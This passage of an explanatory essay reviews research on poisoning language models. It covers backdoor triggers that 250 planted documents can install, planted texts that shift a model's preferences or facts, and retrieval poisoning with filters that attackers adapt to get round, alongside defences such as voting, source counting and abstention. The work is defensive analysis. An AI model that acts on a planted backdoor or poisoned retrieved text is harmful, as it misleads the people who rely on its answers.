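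Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 planted documents but not from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models also learned it after training on about the same number of planted documents, although the largest had by then trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

"Near-constant" is approximate, because the three document counts tested are far apart. Any requirement between 100 and 250 documents fits the results, so the number needed could have risen or fallen by a factor of up to 2.5 from the smallest model to the largest. Under a proportional rule, though, it would have risen 22-fold. The runs with half and double the text isolate the effect of data better, since the model stays the same. Quadrupling the text multiplied the number needed by less than 2.5, while a proportional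 rule predicts a factor of four.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. Teaching the switch took about four batches of planted text, whether the model had already trained on 35,000 ordinary batches or 142,000.

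They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many planted examples were needed. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, success passed 80% with 50 to 90 planted examples for all three dataset sizes. In the formula they fitted to these results, the number needed grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, which is almost no growth. They caution that other formulas could fit as well.

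Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Chang and colleagues saw the same kind of decline for invented facts. Training aimed at the behaviour weakened the backdoor much faster. After Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the backdoor worked less than 30% of the time. They leave open whether such backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

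These experiments measure the combined effect of hundreds of documents. Going from 100 to 250 documents took the models from no backdoor to a reliable one, so each of the extra 150 raised the chance of gibberish by at most 0.7 percentage points on average. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to learn. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more complex triggered behaviour. Its success rate rose as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, but in a single run, 2,500 documents produced it on only 1.4% of prompts.

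### Triggers as new rare subpopulations

Feldman's theory suggests why ordinary text might not dilute a trigger. A phrase that occurs nowhere else in the training data forms its own subpopulation, made up entirely of planted examples. If a model based each prediction only on the most similar training examples, text on other subjects would not affect how it continued that phrase, no matter how much was added.

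Souly and colleagues did not test this interpretation, though some of their results fit it. At first, the language-switching model sometimes also switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Training on clean data soon corrected this, while the response to the trigger itself faded slowly. We would expect this pattern if ordinary text contains many examples like those phrases but none like the trigger.

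The fine-tuning experiments fit too, but they are a weaker test than they seem. To vary the amount of clean data, the researchers changed the number of harmless instructions. The clean examples most similar to the planted ones were harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse. The researchers always used equal numbers of these and the planted examples. The results therefore show that unrelated data don't dilute a backdoor, but not whether related data would.

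The German questions with English answers count against the interpretation, because they did not involve the trigger yet removed most of the backdoor. If triggered inputs were a fully separate subpopulation, those examples should have had no effect on the backdoor. The model evidently handles triggered and ordinary inputs partly in the same way.

To test this interpretation directly, researchers could train models on 250 planted documents and 0, 250 or 2,500 clean ones in which normal text follows the trigger phrase, and separately vary the amount of unrelated text. If the interpretation is right, the number of planted documents needed should rise with the number of clean documents that contain the phrase, but hardly change with the amount of unrelated text.

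The trigger experiments are most comparable to rare facts when no accurate page on the subject exists, because no other training documents in those experiments contradicted the planted ones.

### How clean text dilutes repeated text

Other experiments show that extra clean text does weaken the effect of a fixed number of copies. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted benchmark questions into training text and compared a model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on unseen questions. When a model with 124 million parameters trained on 40 tokens per parameter, 12 copies of each question raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. At 300 tokens per parameter, the researchers detected no gain.

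The main reason is forgetting. When the copies appeared only early in training, even 144 of them had no effect on accuracy after the model trained on another 100 tokens of clean text per parameter. In a 7-billion-parameter model, four copies raised accuracy by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 25,000 training steps.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested dilution on a wider range of texts. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions between 1 and 256 times. On nearly every task, the 8-billion-parameter model needed more copies to memorize a text when it trained on the larger dataset. It also needed fewer copies than the smaller model. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the finished model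 had not memorized them. Copies in the last quarter had more effect than copies spread throughout training.

Some of the biographies complicate the interpretation of triggers as new subpopulations. Wei and colleagues assembled these at random from a database of names, places and other details, so presumably no other text contradicted them. More clean text still weakened their influence, so a lack of contradiction is not enough to prevent dilution.

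Wei and colleagues also found that, in the models trained on 100 billion tokens, inserting a question with its answer once raised accuracy on some tests, including one of trivia questions. This is closer to Feldman's singletons than anything in the trigger experiments, although the test used the same wording as the inserted text.

Planted text can also make a model worse in general, and here its share of the data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse poisoned models predicted ordinary text:

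relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (planted share)^a

The constants C and a are fitted to the results and depend on model size and training time. For a given model and training time, a smaller share does less damage. A few hundred documents among billions would then do almost no general harm, even if they controlled the model's response to one phrase.

### How both findings can hold

The results mostly agree once one separates experiments that enlarged only the data from those that enlarged the model too.

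| Experiment | Change in model size | Change in training text | Effect of a fixed number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues, 12 copies | None | 7.5 times | Falls from 18 points to none detectable |
| Wei and colleagues, 1 to 256 copies | None | 5 times | Falls on nearly every task |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | None | 4 times | About the same |
| Bordt and colleagues, 4 copies | 13 times | None | Rises from 5 points to 20 |
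| Bordt and colleagues, 4 copies | 13 times | 13 times | Rises from 6 points to 16 |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | 22 times | 22 times | About the same |

Adding training text reduces the influence of each copy of a document, while a larger model learns more from each copy. When the model and the training set grow together, these effects roughly cancel, or the effect of model size is stronger.

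*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) offers further evidence that larger models learn more from each exposure. It describes models trained on sequences whose frequencies followed Zipf's law, so some were far rarer than others. Larger models memorized a sequence of a given rarity earlier in training. This held even when the sequences had no structure, so a better grasp of language can't be the whole explanation.

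Memorization can increase abruptly with model size. In experiments described in *Democratizing AI* (2025), models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorized less than 1% of 200 documents word for word after up to six passes, while models with 70 billion parameters memorized about 5% in a single pass. The documents seem to have been Wikipedia pages, which the models had probably already seen before the experiments.

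The threshold Gu and colleagues measured for invented biographies gives a rough idea of how closely the effects cancel. By that threshold, a fact needs about 37% fewer mentions if a model and its data both become 22 times larger. Souly and colleagues could not have detected a change that small, because they tested doses of 100, 250 and 500 documents.

The same rule predicts that quadrupling the text for a model of fixed size should quadruple the number of documents needed, but Souly and colleagues' results rule that out for triggers. Triggers may resist dilution better than book passages because all 250 documents teach one short rule, whereas a model that memorizes a passage has to get many words right. Some dilution could also have gone undetected. With 250 documents, the backdoor's effect was more than four times the level they counted as success, so it could have weakened considerably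 and still met that threshold.

This matters for current models because many developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, or about 214 per parameter. Souly and colleagues tested no more than about 40 tokens per parameter. In a model trained on as many tokens per parameter as Llama 3 70B, 250 documents may not be enough, particularly if they all appear early in training.

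### Groups that keep some honest examples

The trigger experiments had no clean examples of the targeted case. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) studied groups that did have clean examples, and compared models of different sizes trained on the same data. They ran 1,626 poisoning experiments, in which they flipped labels within chosen groups of people, online comments or celebrity photos and measured how far accuracy on each group fell.

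Larger models usually suffered more. The table shows how much greater the average fall was in the largest model than in the smallest.

| Data | One flipped label per honest one | Two flipped labels per honest one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal records (Adult) | 82% greater | 89% greater |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 27% greater | 45% greater |
| Celebrity photos (CelebA) | No difference | 22% greater |

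Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. One was a set of 314 non-toxic comments in the category "buddhist". When there were two flipped labels for every honest one, accuracy on this group fell by 2 percentage points in the smallest language model and by 82 in a larger one. Gupta and colleagues think larger models treat such groups more separately, as the theory of local votes would suggest. A small model classifies these comments much as it classifies others, so honest labels elsewhere help keep it accurate on them.

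The smallest groups were the hardest to poison, with accuracy falling by an average of only 4 points for comments and 9 for photos. Rare cases may still be the easiest to steer, because two features of the design could explain this result. Gupta and colleagues defined the groups by human annotations such as hair colour or religion, and a model might not treat the members of such a group alike. It could then fit the flipped labels without changing its answers on new members, which Feldman calls weak coupling. The researchers also flipped labels in proportion to group size, so the smallest groups had the fewest flipped labels. If the number of planted examples matters more than their share, those groups had too few to have a large effect.

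### Preferences and facts in place of triggers

Someone who wants to promote a product or a false claim needs to change a model's answers to ordinary questions, where the planted text competes with the rest of the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and measured how often each model assigned a statement a higher probability when it favoured the promoted company.

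The amount of planted text was set as a share of the training data, but models that saw similar amounts can still be compared. In each pair in the table, the larger model trained on roughly ten times as much text in total. The shifts are in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size, before and after fine-tuning on clean chat and safety examples.

| Model size | Planted tokens | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
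|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 150 million | 600,000 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |

Before fine-tuning, the amount of planted text predicts the shift better than its share does. Both larger models had a planted share of 0.001%, and they shifted by 11.1 and 11.2 points. The same share shifted the two smaller models by only 3.0 and 4.7 points. In the second pair, however, a similar amount of planted text had less effect on the larger model than on the smaller one.

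Fine-tuning removes most of the larger models' shift. The remaining shift is no greater than in the smaller models, where it was 1.8 and 3.1 points, although differences this small may be noise. So the near-constant count seems to hold roughly for the preferences of raw models, but not for the chat models that people use.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts, such as that insomnia is the inability to sleep. Some of these texts stated the fact correctly and others gave a false answer. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of the texts were false, 27–33% when 50% were false, and over 55% when 90% or more were false. These rates varied little across the 14-fold range of model sizes.

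The total amount of training was fixed, so raising the share of false texts from 10% to 50% also meant five times as many false texts and fewer true ones. The results therefore don't show whether the share or the number of false texts matters when true texts are also present. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to add true texts while keeping the number of false ones constant.

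The models could also give many of the true answers before they were trained on the false texts. Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialized ones, even though earlier training had included many accurate texts about the common facts. Perhaps those texts offered little protection because the false ones came later.

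## Ways to keep rare knowledge while limiting who can steer it

Most proposals for limiting who can steer a model on rare facts either withhold some true answers or shift control from the training data to something else, such as a search index or a list of trusted sites. Only better evidence about the facts can make a model both more accurate and harder to steer. A good test case is a retired referee's birthday that appears in only three sources, all honest: a local newspaper, a football club's website and a town newsletter.

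### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit each training example to one vote. Their method has three steps:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of k groups. It uses only the content of that example, so adding an example never moves the others.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. All k models answer each question, and the most common answer wins.

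A planted example affects one group and so changes at most one vote. In the worst case it takes a vote from the leading answer and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. An answer is therefore certain to survive this many added or removed examples, rounded down:

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − tie) / 2

Here "tie" is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If 1,000 models all agree, the answer withstands 499 or 500 planted documents, depending on the tie rule. The best argument for the method is that this guarantee holds whatever the planted documents say, so a forger can't defeat it by writing more convincingly.

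The referee's three pages reach at most three of the 1,000 models. If the other 997 guess at random among 365 dates, the true date gets about six votes on average, while the most popular wrong date typically gets eight or nine. Real models would probably do worse, because models trained on similar text tend to make the same guesses. If most of them guessed 1 January, the method would certify 1 January, because its certificate guarantees only that planted examples can't change the answer.

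Levine and Feizi's image results show how much the method depends on good coverage. The last column gives the number of training images that can be added or removed with half of the test images still guaranteed to get the right label.

| Task | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
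| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Objects in photos (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Objects in photos (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Objects in photos (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as fewer than half are right |

When 3,000 models each train on about 20 digits, each model is wrong half the time, but their vote is still 93% accurate because their errors mostly cancel out. Photos of objects vary much more, so 50 per model are too few.

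If the developer trusts the images and worries only about false labels, they can train every model on all the images and divide only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises to 89.0%, and the predictions for half of the test images withstand 392 changed labels. This method would not help preserve the referee's birthday. Every model could learn from the rest of the text on the three pages, but the date is the label, so only the models assigned those pages would be trained on it.

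A better remedy is to have a model abstain if it has no training example similar to the question, as in a version Wang and colleagues tested. Only the three informed models would then vote on the referee's birthday, and the formula guarantees that one planted page couldn't change their answer. Two planted pages could change it if both landed in groups with honest pages, but with 1,000 groups this is unlikely unless the forger can choose the groups. Usually a forger would need three pages to tie and four to win, the same as if someone had counted the pages. Each informed model would also have to learn the date from a single page, which the small language models in experiments with invented facts could rarely do.

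*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example to train several models. The referee's pages would then influence more votes, but so would each forged page, and the balance between them would stay about the same.

Adding models to the vote protects common facts better but loses more of the rare ones. If the lethal dose conjecture is right, voting among the most data-efficient learners is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so no other scheme could do much better without more information.

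### Requiring several independent sources

A developer could instead have a model answer only when at least three independent sources agree. In the Zipf example with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency of 1/(11.4 × i), because 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50,000 is about 11.4. Its expected number of examples is about 4,390/i, which is below three for every subpopulation after the 1,462nd. The share of queries that concern these subpopulations is:

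(1/1,463 + 1/1,464 + … + 1/50,000) / 11.4 ≈ 3.53 / 11.4 ≈ 31%

The rule loses fewer correct answers than this suggests, because many of these queries have no source, so the learner could not have answered them anyway. The next table uses the actual number of examples in the sample instead of the expected number. It is based on the assumptions that each example is an independent source and that the labels of other examples do not help.

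| Sources required | Queries left unanswered | Queries lost because of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 8% |
| 3 | 29% | 12% |
| 5 | 35% | 18% |
| 10 | 41% | 24% |

Requiring three sources gives up correct answers to about 12% of queries, but someone who wants to invent a fact that no honest page mentions then needs three pages instead of one. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how hard it is to fake a source. If anyone can set up three websites in an afternoon, the rule withholds many true facts and hardly slows a forger down. The rule therefore depends on checking who is behind the pages as well as counting them.

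The referee's birthday, with three sources, just passes. It would fail if the developer noticed that the newsletter had copied the date from the newspaper. A forger with three sites that looked unrelated would also pass. If the forged date contradicted the real one, each would have three sources, and the learner would again face a tie.

Defenders of source-counting can point out that texts by one forger tend to resemble each other. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 cases in which attackers planted several texts about the same question. In 862 cases, an algorithm that groups similar texts put all the planted ones in one group. Counting each group as one source would leave most of these attackers with one vote.

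Honest texts about an obscure subject also resemble each other, and a filter has little else to compare them with. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called TrustRAG in *CamoDocs*. It removes suspiciously similar texts and texts that conflict with what the model already knows. They used questions about invented news events, so the model had to rely on the texts it received. With no attack, the filter removed 91% of the texts, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. They also developed an attack whose texts are less tightly grouped, so an attacker may be able to avoid the similarity that honest authors produce by accident.

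### Saying "I don't know"

Models could also decline to answer when they are unsure, though it matters whether they are unsure because they have no source or because they have only one.

The earlier estimate, that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of them appear only once in its training data, builds on a theorem by Kalai and Vempala (2023) in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It holds even if the data contain no errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

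error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples that are the only ones to answer their question, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the data. If s is 20%, N is a billion and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learner whose error rate is at most about 20% in this case, so the bound is nearly exact.

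These errors come mainly from questions about things the data never mention, which make up 17% of queries in the Zipf example, and need not involve facts that appear once. A model that answered "I don't know" to all of those questions would lose only a few lucky guesses. Kalai and Vempala find no similar statistical reason for a model to get facts wrong that tend to appear more than once, so a large enough model need not guess the referee's birthday.

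But a model that abstains only when it has no source is as easy to steer as before, because one forged page gives it a source to answer from. To resist a single forged page, the model must also abstain when it has only one source, which in the Zipf example means abstaining on another 8% of queries.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the penalty for a wrong answer, so that they can determine when to abstain. If a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns none and an error loses L points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With L = 9, the threshold is 90%. Suppose that 95% of birthdays with a single source are correct. A model that assigned each of them a 95% chance of being right would repeat them all, including the forged ones. It would withhold them only if the error rate reached 10%. A lone forger can therefore succeed because most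 other single-source birthdays are correct, and a penalty high enough to make the model withhold the forged birthday would make it withhold the correct ones too.

Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The percentages of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the scores they report.

| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
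|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Every model lost some correct answers but avoided many more wrong ones. This is a strong case for using abstention to reduce guessing, but a much weaker one for using it to defend against steering. If someone has repeated a forged date often enough for the model to learn it thoroughly, the model will give the same date twice and pass the check. The check could also suppress rare truths, because a model that has only half learned the referee's birthday from three pages may give two different dates and so withhold the true one.

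Like voting, abstention picks a point on the trade-off between keeping rare knowledge and limiting who can steer it. At one extreme, a model that always says "I don't know" would make no errors, as Kalai and colleagues note. It would be impossible to steer, but it would also be useless.

### Looking facts up

A model doesn't need to memorize a fact that it can look up. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds the texts most relevant to a question, and the model bases its answer on them. Kandpal and colleagues gave open language models the three best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia for each question. Accuracy improved for facts of every frequency, but most for rare ones, on which the models no longer did badly. The search program still found the right paragraph somewhat less often when fewer documents covered the subject.

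Searching a database is the most promising way to keep rare knowledge. Kalai and Vempala's analysis supports it too, even if the database contains only the training data, because a database can store a title or a date exactly. Finding any one of the referee's three pages would be enough for a correct answer.

Retrieval still leaves the answer dependent on a few texts, though, and makes that dependence more direct. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five texts per question in a database of 2,681,468 legitimate ones, and the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. The system retrieved five texts at a time, so the planted ones usually filled all five places. When it retrieved more, it included legitimate texts too, and the attack succeeded less often. The size of the database gave no protection, because only the retrieved texts affect the answer.

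Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the referee's case in *TriShieldRAG*, varying how many of the five retrieved texts were planted. One planted text produced the attacker's answer to 13 of 100 questions, and two produced it for 42. A majority vote would have ignored the planted texts both times. Mohanty and colleagues had expected their system to be safe as long as fewer than half of the texts were planted, but the measured limits were 21%, 25% and 56% on three collections. The comparison with a majority vote is not exact, because an honest text can be relevant to a question without answering it, so two planted texts may have faced fewer than three correct claims. A forger has an advantage because he can write a text that answers the question directly, while a newsletter may mention a birthday only in passing.

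Their system combined three defences. It screened documents on entry, ranked retrieved texts partly by how trustworthy their source was, and compared the answers of three models from different companies. The defences reduced the original attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. After the attacker adapted to the first defence, the rate was 62%, compared with 56% for a system with no defences. Comparing models failed because all three received the same retrieved texts. In one test, their agreement reached 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1 while the attack succeeded almost every time.

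Mohanty and colleagues consider RobustRAG a more principled method. A model answers from each retrieved text separately, and the method then combines the answers. This is much like the vote among separately trained models, except that it happens when someone asks a question and only the retrieved texts get a vote. This removes the 997 uninformed voters. The referee's three honest pages would outvote two forged ones, and the model would not have to learn anything in training.

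These defenses still need most of the retrieved texts to be genuine. Jung and colleagues found RobustRAG ineffective against attacks that supplied half or more of the retrieved texts. *RAGSentinel* (2026) guarantees that its filter will remove planted texts, but only if most of the texts are genuine.

Retrieval thus moves control from the people who write the training data to those who write the pages that a search ranks highest. A forged page takes effect as soon as the search program indexes it, whereas a forger who targets training has to wait for the next model, which may not learn the fact.

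### Tracing and removing false sources

A chatbot that links to its source lets readers judge that source, even if a single page can still decide the answer. Anyone who had opened the bixonimania papers could have read that they were made up. When a model answers from memory, neither the reader nor the developer can easily tell where the answer came from.

Removing a page is also much easier from a search index than from a trained model. An operator can delete the page from the index, and the next answer will no longer use it. To remove the page's influence from a trained model, the developer has to retrain the model without the page or any near-copies. Partition voting would reduce this work because each document affects only one of the models.

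Mohanty and colleagues describe RAGForensics, a tool that uses a language model to search for planted texts once someone suspects an attack. They regard it as a complement to blocking attacks because it starts after the damage is done.

Tracing shortens the time a forged page can mislead people, but it can't prevent the first false answers. How much it shortens that time depends on how soon someone notices the forgery, and few people ask about rare facts. If one person a month asks for the referee's birthday, and one in twenty of them checks the source and spots the forgery, the page will last 20 months on average. At the same rate of checking, a false claim about Einstein would probably last less than a day because many more people ask about him.

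Tracing probably does better than this, for two reasons. First, the people most likely to notice a wrong answer are those with a stake in it, such as the referee or the owner of a slandered hotel, and a link shows them whom to complain to. Second, someone who steers many rare answers has to leave many pages behind. If one is discovered, the operator can examine everything else from the same source and correct answers that nobody had yet questioned. This becomes less effective as a contributor uses more names, and is least effective when every page has a different one.

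Tracing a false answer to the training example behind it may be nearly sufficient for honest mistakes, since a newspaper that misprinted a date has no reason to resist a correction. Tracing is only a partial substitute for keeping each example's influence low when someone is steering the model deliberately. It is a poor substitute when the first false answer does the harm, as with a question about the dose of a rare medicine.

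### Evidence from outside the training data

Source reputation is the easiest kind of outside evidence to obtain. Suppose the three local sites are each right about birthdays 80% of the time and Wikipedia 99% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other 364 dates. The local sites all give one date for the referee and Wikipedia gives another. If the local sites make their errors independently, the odds favour their date by about 86,000 to 1, because three separate errors would hardly ever produce the same wrong date. If one person wrote all three pages, so that together they are only as reliable as one, the odds favour Wikipedia's date by about 25 to 1.

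Even accurate reputation scores are not enough unless the developer also knows whether the sources are independent. Relying heavily on reputation also makes trusted sites more attractive to forgers. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Pages by honest but unknown authors also get little weight, though these authors may be the only ones who write about, say, a retired referee. Reputation improves the trade-off where it indicates who is honest, but a score that only reflects fame shifts control to the people who can write on famous sites.

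Checking facts against a source the forger can't edit, such as a birth register, is more reliable. It can settle a conflict even when equal numbers of pages support each date. It also lets the model keep a true date that appears on only one page, which no voting or counting rule can do safely. But checking takes a lot of time. In the Zipf example, covering every subpopulation that has only one or two examples would take about 10,500 checks, or 875 hours at five minutes each. Together, these subpopulations account for about 12% of queries. The long tail of the web contains many millions of such facts, and many of them aren't in any register. A developer could save effort by checking a fact only when someone asks about it, or only when an error would be serious.

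Finally, developers could collect more honest data, though collecting more of everything seems to do little for rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues note that making a training set about five times larger usually brings only small gains in accuracy. Combining different collections also helps little, because they tend to cover the same things. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with one another.

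In the Zipf example, five times as many examples from the same 50,000 subpopulations would reduce the share of queries with fewer than three examples from 29% to 15%, but only because the new data adds no new rare subjects.

It would make more sense to look for more sources on poorly documented subjects. If someone digitized the archive of a regional newspaper or a shelf of school yearbooks, thousands of people with one source might gain a second and a third. A model would then have more varied text to learn from about each person, and a forger would need four pages instead of two to outvote the genuine ones. This would improve both accuracy and protection, which none of the voting, counting or abstention rules can do with the existing data.
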